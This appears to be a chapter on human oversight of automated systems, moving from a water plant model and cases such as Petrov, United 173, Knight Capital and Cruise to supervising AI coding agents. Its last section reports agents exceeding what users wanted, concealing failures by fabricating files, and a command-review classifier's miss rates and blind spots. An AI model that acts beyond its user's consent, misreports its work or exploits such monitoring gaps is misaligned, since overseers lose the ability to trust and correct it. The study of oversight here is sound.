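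At the water plant, the upper bound depends on how many more tests the supervisor has time to run, assuming that waiting does no harm and that each test's errors are independent.

| Tests there is still time for | Close the valve now if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 5% |

After the alarm, the chance of a fault is 8.7%, so a supervisor with time for a test should run one. A bad result raises the chance to 64%. If there is time for only one more test, that is above the bound, and the supervisor should close the valve. A normal result lowers the chance to 0.5%, and the supervisor can leave the valve open or, with nothing more urgent to do, test again. But a supervisor who can't get any result in time should close the valve at 8.7%. A supervisor can therefore be right to wait at first and then close the valve a few minutes later, even without new evidence.

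Nobody expects a supervisor to calculate these bounds at the panel. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the threshold model to describe how primary care doctors decide whether to refer patients with possible heart disease. They take a history, examine the patient and perhaps order laboratory tests, until the disease seems likely enough to refer the patient or unlikely enough not to. The model is useful there for describing how the doctors reason, but it does not show that they set the bounds in the right place.

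### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case in which waiting worked happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

Petrov decided that the warning was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that he expected the United States to start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he also distrusted the recently installed system, and ground-based radars still had not confirmed the launches minutes later.

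The radars' silence was weaker evidence of a false alarm than the small number of missiles. Forden and colleagues write that the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might give Soviet leaders 15 minutes' warning. The satellites were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes. The radars would therefore probably have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack either, so at that stage their silence was almost no evidence that the alarm was false. The missile count was not conclusive either, because it depended on Petrov's assumption about American strategy, and more launches could have followed.

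Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says that Petrov had little time to think and quotes him as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. An account held by the National Security Archive says that he was certain nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack.

Petrov was right, but a good outcome does not prove that he followed a good rule. A supervisor at the water plant who ignores one alarm has a 10 in 11 chance of being right, but ignoring it costs eight times as much on average as testing first. An officer who dismissed every warning of only a few missiles would also dismiss a warning of a real attack of that size. No such attack has happened, so we cannot tell from history how often that rule would fail.

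The consequences of launching give a stronger reason for caution. Launching missiles on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and launching them in a real attack would not stop the missiles already in flight. If acting does more harm than it prevents, the threshold is above 100%, and no warning is strong enough to justify it. Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object that being ready to retaliate prevents attacks, a benefit this calculation omits because it covers only one night. Petrov was also deciding what to report, not whether to launch, and Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who had the authority to launch.

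Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so it could always see the American missile fields from two angles. Sunlight was very unlikely to fool both satellites at once, so later officers had a check that Petrov lacked. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four nuclear false alarms besides the Cuban missile crisis, and in three of them officers decided not to respond after space-based sensors showed no sign of a launch.

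Soviet investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat for faults in the system. If an organisation wants supervisors to question alarms, it must judge those supervisors by the information they had and the checks they made, even when their decisions turn out to be wrong.

### United 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and heard a loud thump. The aircraft swung to the right, and no light came on to confirm that the main wheels had locked. The crew circled near the airport while they investigated. About an hour later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

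The times below come from the cockpit recording and radio messages in the official report, which AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:12 | The crew report the gear problem; they have about 13,300 pounds of fuel |
| About 17:40 | The captain tells the company he has 7,000 pounds and will wait another 15 or 20 minutes |
| 17:44 | He agrees to a landing time of about 18:05 |
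| 17:49 | 5,000 pounds remain |
| 17:50 | The flight engineer warns that another 15 minutes will leave them very low on fuel |
| 17:57 | 4,000 pounds remain; the captain sends the flight engineer to check on the cabin |
| 18:01 | The aircraft is about 9 km from the airport, but the crew accept a turn away from it |
| 18:02 | 3,000 pounds remain |
| 18:06 | The captain decides to land, and an engine fails almost at once |
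| 18:07 | He asks for clearance to land, about 35 km from the airport |
| 18:13 | The last engines fail |

Checking was sensible at first. Within about half an hour, the crew had done every check in the manual, including looking at mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed that the main wheels were down and locked. The company's maintenance staff agreed that nothing more could be done. After that, nothing else the crew learned about the landing gear would have changed their decision to land, so further investigation had no value. Preparing the passengers for a rough landing still had some value, but the captain later said he thought it would take 10 to 15 minutes and that the cabin staff could finish during the approach.

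The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) concluded that the aircraft could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction. It said the crew should have set a deadline for starting the approach, allowing for inaccurate fuel gauges and a second landing attempt.

The crew had the figures they needed to set a time limit. The aircraft burned about 220 pounds of fuel a minute, so the 13,334 pounds it had at the start would last about an hour. The crew could have reserved 3,300 pounds for 15 minutes of flying, to cover the approach and a second attempt, and another 1,240 pounds, about the probable error of the fuel display, in case the display read too high. That would have left them 40 minutes to work on the problem before turning towards the airport at about 17:52.

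The crew read out the fuel quantity several times, but nobody converted it into minutes of flying time. The NTSB found that apparently nobody was specifically assigned to watch the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel without clearly saying that the aircraft had to land. According to FLYING's *A Watershed Event*, the accident led to crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and make decisions better.

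The captain of United 173 investigated for too long and the pilots at Kegworth acted too soon, but neither crew decided at the start how long they could safely investigate. Telling crews to take their time would have helped at Kegworth but made the United 173 crash at Portland more likely. Setting a deadline could have helped both crews see how much time they had and when to stop.

### A few actions from memory

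Some emergencies leave no time to read a procedure, so pilots and plant operators learn a few immediate actions by heart. After those, they turn to a written checklist. At the water plant, the supervisor might memorise only two steps, checking whether both sensors are low and closing the valve if they are.

The list has to be short because surprise can disrupt even a recently practised procedure, as it did for the pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment. In a 2013 trial by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, operating-theatre teams handling simulated emergencies missed 6% of the important steps when they had written checklists and 23% when they didn't. The trial supports writing down most of a procedure, but it doesn't show how many steps people can safely memorise.

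A memorised action is also dangerous if it suits only one of several faults that look alike. Designers should therefore choose immediate actions that are right, or at least harmless, for every likely cause.

### A second person before an irreversible step

Before an airline crew shuts down an engine, one pilot commonly puts a hand on the engine control and the other confirms that it is the correct one. If each pilot would wrongly approve one shutdown in 10, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve only one in 100. But if the second pilot accepts whatever the first one says, the check only delays the shutdown.

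The evidence for second checks is mixed. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second person did not stop students from following an automated aid's wrong instructions. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that having two nurses check a medicine instead of one reduces errors. People often do second checks badly, so these results don't show that such checks never work, but requiring two signatures is not enough.

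The second person should look at the evidence before hearing the first person's conclusion. At the water plant, the supervisor could phone a colleague and ask, "What do you make of the chlorine readings?" instead of, "The pump has failed, do you agree?" A 4-minute call would use a quarter of the time margin. The call makes sense before an irreversible action, such as emptying a storage tank, but usually not before closing a valve that the supervisor can reopen.

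### A deadline for the diagnosis

A deadline should specify the time, the action to take if the cause is still uncertain, and who tracks the time. For the water plant, the procedure might read, "If a test has not ruled out a fault within 12 minutes of the alarm, close the valve." This leaves 4 minutes of the margin for delays. But on the night with a 6-minute margin, 12 minutes would be too late. The display should count down from the current estimate of the margin, or the plant should set its deadline for the worst conditions it reasonably expects.

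United 173 shows why a deadline is needed, but a single accident cannot show how often deadlines prevent such accidents. The airline's manual required the captain to tell the cabin staff how much time they had to prepare, and he did not, so a written rule may not be enough. An automatic countdown is harder to forget, and a second person responsible for tracking the time can speak up when the supervisor is absorbed in the fault.

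A deadline may also require a supervisor to stop the supply when they are close to finding a harmless cause. That is acceptable when the action does little harm and is reversible, but a deadline for an irreversible action could force a hasty response.

### Naming what would prove the explanation wrong

Before acting on an explanation, the supervisor can say aloud what they would expect to see if it were wrong. A supervisor who blames a low reading on a dirty sensor might say, "If the pump is failing, the other sensor will be low too," and then check that sensor. At Kegworth, the pilots could have done the same by checking for high vibration on the left engine before shutting down the right one.

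Evidence from other settings suggests that this kind of prompt can help. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, students with strong views on the death penalty judged research on it. They were less biased when asked to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but asking them to be fair and unbiased did not reduce their bias. The students had no alarm, no deadline and no equipment to check, so the method still needs testing with supervisors in realistic drills.

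The log can show whether supervisors are following these procedures. If they have 10 minutes to spare but close the valve after a single low reading without testing, they are acting too soon. If they repeat tests after the deadline, or keep investigating when no result would change what they do, they are waiting too long. Managers should look for both patterns, even in cases that ended well.

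## Choosing interventions that do little harm if mistaken

So far, the water plant supervisor's only way to intervene has been to close the valve and cut off the supply. A needless stop does 50 units of harm, so the supervisor needs a fairly strong suspicion to justify closing the valve. If a less harmful step were available, the supervisor could act on a weaker suspicion and find out more afterwards.

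### From asking to stopping

Most automated systems allow several interventions short of a full stop.

| Intervention | At the water plant | Cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Have a colleague test a sample | A few minutes of the time margin |
| Slow down | Halve the flow, so that water takes longer to reach the taps | Low pressure in tall buildings |
| Hold | Supply the town from a reserve tank for 20 minutes | Refilling the tank, and having no reserve until it is full |
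| Limit the scope | Stop the doser from changing the dose by more than 10% | The doser cannot keep up with a real change in demand |
| Hand over | Set the dose by hand | A supervisor who is out of practice may set it badly |
| Reverse | Restore yesterday's software | The plant loses any improvements made since |
| Stop | Close the valve | No water, at a cost of 50 units |

The interventions are listed roughly from least to most drastic, but the order can change with the situation. If the supervisor hasn't dosed by hand for a year, doing so may do more harm than closing the valve. Gaube and colleagues add that a step's feasibility also depends on how much effort it takes and how often the supervisor needs it. For example, phoning a colleague is easy once a night but not 20 times.

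### What a holding action is worth

A holding action is a reversible step that limits harm while the supervisor finds out more. Suppose that switching to the reserve tank costs 4 units, and that the supervisor uses the 20 minutes to run the five-minute water test, closing the valve only if the test indicates a fault. The average cost is then

cost of holding and testing = 4 + 2.5 + 95 × probability of a fault

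The last two terms are the cost of the stops that follow a bad test result and the cost of the faults that the test misses. Holding is the cheapest option when the probability of a fault is between about 0.7% and about 46%. Below that range it is cheaper to leave the valve open, and above it, to close the valve at once. Without a tank or test, closing the valve is justified once the probability of a fault exceeds 5%.

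The tank is most useful when time is short. On the night with a 6-minute margin, the supervisor's best choice without the tank was to close the valve at every alarm, at a cost of 50 units. Switching to the tank immediately extends the margin to 26 minutes and lowers the average cost to about 21 units, including the cost of late responses.

With the tank available, a supervisor who would have waited for a deeper dip can act on the first one, so fewer responses come late. A supervisor who would have closed the valve on a single low reading can use the tank instead, and loses 4 units if the sensor was dirty. But the tank runs out after 20 minutes. If the supervisor has learned nothing by then, they face the same choice without a reserve, so a holding action also needs a deadline.

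### Letting the machine act first

The plant could also have the alarm switch to the tank automatically and let the supervisor decide what to do next. At the 95% setting, the alarm gives about 88 false alerts a year. Switching to the tank each time would cost about 350 units a year, whereas closing the valve would cost 4,400 in needless stops. An automatic step can therefore respond to weak evidence only if the step costs little.

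In a typical pressurised-water nuclear reactor, four separate sets of instruments measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. If two of the four show a value outside its limits, the protection system cuts the power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. They also fall if the electricity supply fails.

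Requiring two of four sets of instruments to signal a problem before the system shuts down protects against both missed problems and false shutdowns. Suppose each set misses a real problem one time in 100 and gives a false signal one time in 100 when all is well. If their errors are independent, the system misses about four real problems in a million and shuts down falsely about six times in 10,000. A single set would make each kind of error one time in 100.

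People still have to look after the reactor once it has shut down, because the fuel needs cooling. The fuel gives off about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power as heat at first, and still about 1.5% an hour later. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut itself down within about 10 seconds, and the operators made their mistake with the cooling water afterwards.

Needless shutdowns are expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth about a million dollars at $40 per megawatt-hour. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. Engineers have since reduced that to fewer than one without giving up the automatic protection.

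### Trading halts

American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall very far in a day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) sets out the rules. Before 3:25 p.m., all the exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. A halt gives people time to assess what is happening, and auctions then set new prices.

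The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. One halt came a second after the market opened, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry advisers. A commentator in IFLR's *PRIMER* objects that halting just after the opening makes no sense, because the market has already been closed all night. An industry task force considered such early halts and left the rule unchanged.

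The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that the halts did not appear to have caused harm, but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. On three of the four days the index closed down more than 7%, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without a halt.

Automatic protection may also lead people to stop watching, as with the Volvo drivers who expected the car to brake. The water plant's alarm misses 5% of faults, so it would fail to switch to the tank about once every two years. A supervisor who relied on it completely would let unsafe water through each time. The designer can keep the supervisor involved by requiring a test result before the plant returns to its normal supply, but this does not help with faults the alarm misses.

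### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, that setting still switched on Power Peg.

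Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the software that counted those shares, and did not test Power Peg again. When Power Peg started running again in 2012, it therefore sent orders continuously, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, though they look like obvious clues now. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

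Once the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block new orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but no procedure for halting the router that was sending the orders. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders.

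In one attempt at a repair, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now switched it on there as well, because the staff had restored the old software without restoring the old meaning of the setting. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but trying it on one server first would have reduced the damage from a wrong diagnosis.

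Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault, or about $100 million every 10 minutes. If disconnecting the router for 10 minutes would have cost, say, $1 million in lost business, even a 1% chance of such a fault would have justified disconnecting it. The staff did not know these figures at the time, so they needed a rule in advance. The SEC found that Knight should have given them clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

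### The Cruise crash

An intervention can also do harm if the state it aims for is unsafe. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again.

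Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

Such a car tries to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the lowest-risk option. A car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a traffic lane, but in this crash a person was under the car, so any movement was dangerous.

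Koopman's timeline shows the car moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, which left no one time to check. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It came to rest after about 9 seconds because the software had detected a slipping wheel. The software never detected that someone was trapped, and without the slipping wheel the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

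The remote staff might well have kept the car still if it had waited for them. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The investigation cites notes from an earlier interview with a remote worker who saw the woman thrown onto the hood and heard bumps. This evidence is second-hand because the law firm could not question the worker. But a camera on the side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout.

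Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its car to move away quickly partly because driverless taxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Waiting cars can obstruct a city, as Waymo's did during the power cut, but collisions are much rarer than requests for routine help, so this rule would block far fewer roads. Cruise changed its software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

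### Five questions for the designer

A designer should first ask whether a safe state exists. An aircraft in flight has none until it lands. Even closing the water plant's valve can be dangerous if a hospital or a fire crew needs the water. If the safe state depends on the situation, the software has to recognise the situation correctly or wait for someone who can.

It also matters whether the step can be undone. The supervisor can reopen the valve, but dirty water may seep into leaking pipes while the pressure is low, and reopening the valve would not undo that harm. A short trading halt ends automatically, which suits a market, but the plant's holding action should not end by sending water that may be unsafe back to the taps.

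The designer must also decide who may take the step without permission. If the plant's supervisor must spend 10 minutes getting a manager's consent, the time margin shrinks from 16 minutes to 6. The supervisor should therefore be free to use the tank and the valve on their own, even if draining the tank requires a second person.

An intervention also has to work while the system is failing. A stop button is useless if its command has to pass through software that has frozen. The water plant could fit a spring that closes the valve when the power fails, much as a reactor drops its control rods, but then every outage would also shut off the water.

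Finally, the designer should ask whether anyone has tried the step under realistic conditions. The MWCB Working Group reports that the organisations that distribute market data test trading halts four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening after a halt lasting the rest of the day, and they later agreed on a common procedure. The SEC reports that about 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts of March 2020 and had to be cancelled. Cruise had a written plan for serious accidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

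### Whether easy stopping invites overuse

If stopping is easy, people may do it too often. Three needless switches to the reserve tank every day would cost the water plant about 4,400 units a year, as much as closing the valve at every false alarm. But a high share of needless switches does not prove overuse. At the 0.7% threshold, the tank is worth using even if only about one switch in 140 responds to a real fault.

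Trading halts show how hard it is to choose the right threshold. In 1988 the exchanges set the first halt at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then nearly 12%. They raised the threshold to 350 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that it was first triggered, that October, by a fall of only 4.5%. Prices fell again when trading resumed. The Los Angeles Times article *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports a concern that halts came too quickly and might set off panic selling. The exchanges moved the first halt to 10% in 1998. In May 2010 the market fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt, and in 2012 the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%.

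Needless stops can also lead designers to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it delayed its car's emergency braking. If Koopman is right about Cruise, complaints about stopped taxis had a similar effect.

Toyota's assembly lines suggest that people can use a stop mechanism often without doing much harm. Any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, so most pulls cause little disruption.

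This evidence is indirect, because none of these cases compares supervisors who could stop a system easily with similar supervisors who could not. Making the reserve tank harder to use would reduce needless switches but also delay necessary ones. The plant's managers could instead add up what the switches cost each month and check whether the supervisor tested the water each time. A supervisor who often switches to the tank and then runs no test is using it to put off a decision.

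## Overseeing AI agents

The water plant's doser can only add more chlorine or less, so a designer can list most of the ways it might fail. An AI agent is harder to plan for because it carries out a task in many steps, using tools and changing files or other systems. If the plant asks an agent to make the doser's alarm software less noisy, the agent might read the code, edit several files, run tests, delete old logs and restart the alarm. Nobody will have written those steps down beforehand, because agents are mainly useful for tasks whose steps can't all be listed in advance.

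Agents also work quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the AI company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. A turn is the stretch Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. A user who waits until the end of one of these long turns has a lot to catch up on.

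After finishing a task, an AI agent reports what it has done, usually in fluent and confident prose that is poor evidence of success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. A supervisor who relies on the agent's report is much like the operators at Three Mile Island, who relied on a light that showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position.

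An agent's supervisor is usually the user who asked for the work, so they want it finished, and refusing approval delays it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit if the work is approved. A programmer working alone cannot follow this recommendation, though a company can.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| What the supervisor does | What they can judge | Main weakness |
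|---|---|---|
| Approves each command | Whether this step is dangerous | Many prompts, nearly all of them harmless |
| Approves a plan | Whether the approach makes sense | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Watches, and interrupts if necessary | Whether the work is going off course | The harm may come before the supervisor notices |
| Reviews the finished work | Whether the result is right | Too late for anything irreversible |

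A supervisor who gives either kind of approval is "in the loop", though a plan needs approval only once. A supervisor who watches and interrupts is "on the loop".

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers planned work together with their agents and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which may explain why. One developer also found that correcting an agent while it was working did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

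Some developers also set limits before the work began, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Like the water plant's block on doses outside the safe range, these limits work without anyone's attention, but only against dangers someone has thought of.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% and announced that an automatic check would replace most of the prompts for many customers. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

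An approval rate of 97% could result from either careful review or habit. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of all commands. In that case, users who reject 3% are rejecting 30 times as many commands as safety requires, and they may still be approving the dangerous ones.

Judging a plan also differs from judging a command. Users see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. The 39% rejection rate therefore does not measure how well people notice danger. It does suggest that many users read the plans, since people are unlikely to reject two in five out of habit.

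Many users had already stopped approving every command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an industrial plant, alarms switched off that often would be a sign that the alarm system was not working.

### The planted command

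Anthropic paid a research firm to test whether people notice a dangerous command, in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded fault, and approving it would not run anything dangerous.

By Anthropic's figures, 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while its classifier, an AI model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

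| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the commands. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

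Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired, or dozens of harmless prompts may have led them to expect another. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

These results warrant caution. Anthropic was evaluating its own classifier and defending a change to its own product. The testers worked in a prepared environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also counts only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

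I doubt these objections could close the gap between 14% and 89%, but they do make 14% a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a database that she built and will have to repair.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on what else the safety system flagged.

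### What the classifier misses

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A fast first stage screens commands, and a slower second stage rechecks any that the first stops. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the usual tradeoff between the two kinds of error.

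The 52 dangerous commands in that test were real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

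False blocks matter less here than false alarms do in a control room. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six is justified. A person who received that many false alarms might start to ignore them, but a blocked agent only has to look for another way to do the job, and it usually finds one.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a takeover by a user who may not have approved anything for an hour and must now judge the commands of an agent that keeps getting blocked, with little idea of what led up to them.

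### How experienced users supervise

More experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

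Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting. The figures fit this interpretation, but they do not show that the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm. Users who approve nothing beforehand have more to interrupt, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. When an AI model classified the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude Code being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

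Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces how much monitoring the user has to do, but it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments, and counting its questions cannot show whether it is.

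### Defects that pass the tests

A supervisor who reviews finished work has time to think, but still has to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

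In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Exposing this error requires a test other than the supplied example, such as entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so a manager would learn very little by asking supervisors whether they are sure.

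The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at this task's requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. Almost everyone checked something, but the most common failure was choosing an irrelevant check, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to review its own work. Participants who chose a relevant check usually found the defect.

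Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, and included more time without typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. A company that judges its supervisors by how busy they look would therefore misjudge their work.

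A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, success rates before and after a visible failure were almost identical, at 39% and 40%, so the effect appears only when the later tasks are divided by timing.

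Participants succeeded on 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They had seen their results between rounds, and some said this had made them suspicious, but practice could also explain the improvement. The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to any particular program. I would put more weight on where the attempts failed.

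### Developers' shortcuts

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on similar evidence in their everyday work. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, several trusted the agent. One developer, who had delivered a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit".

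Each shortcut is reasonable under some conditions. Passing tests are good evidence if someone has chosen tests that would fail when the code is wrong, as several developers said. Dissanayake's participants show what happens when no one has chosen such tests. Comparing two agents' answers, as one developer did, helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

The alternative is to read everything, and one developer said they approved every line of important code. But agents produce a lot of code, and developers need longer to understand it than code they wrote themselves. If a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts, and the developer has to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness.

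Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used the agents available in the summer of 2025. The interviews show which shortcuts exist but cannot show how common each one is or how many errors it lets through.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a supervisor needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that repeated approvals wear down attention. The agent also takes over the work that would have maintained people's judgement and skill, a problem Bainbridge described in process plants. As the agent takes on more, the supervisor becomes less able to catch errors.

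Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed all of it.

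Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user has to authorise the action. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply seems stronger to me, because fast change could also remove some of the problems people would have had to adapt to.

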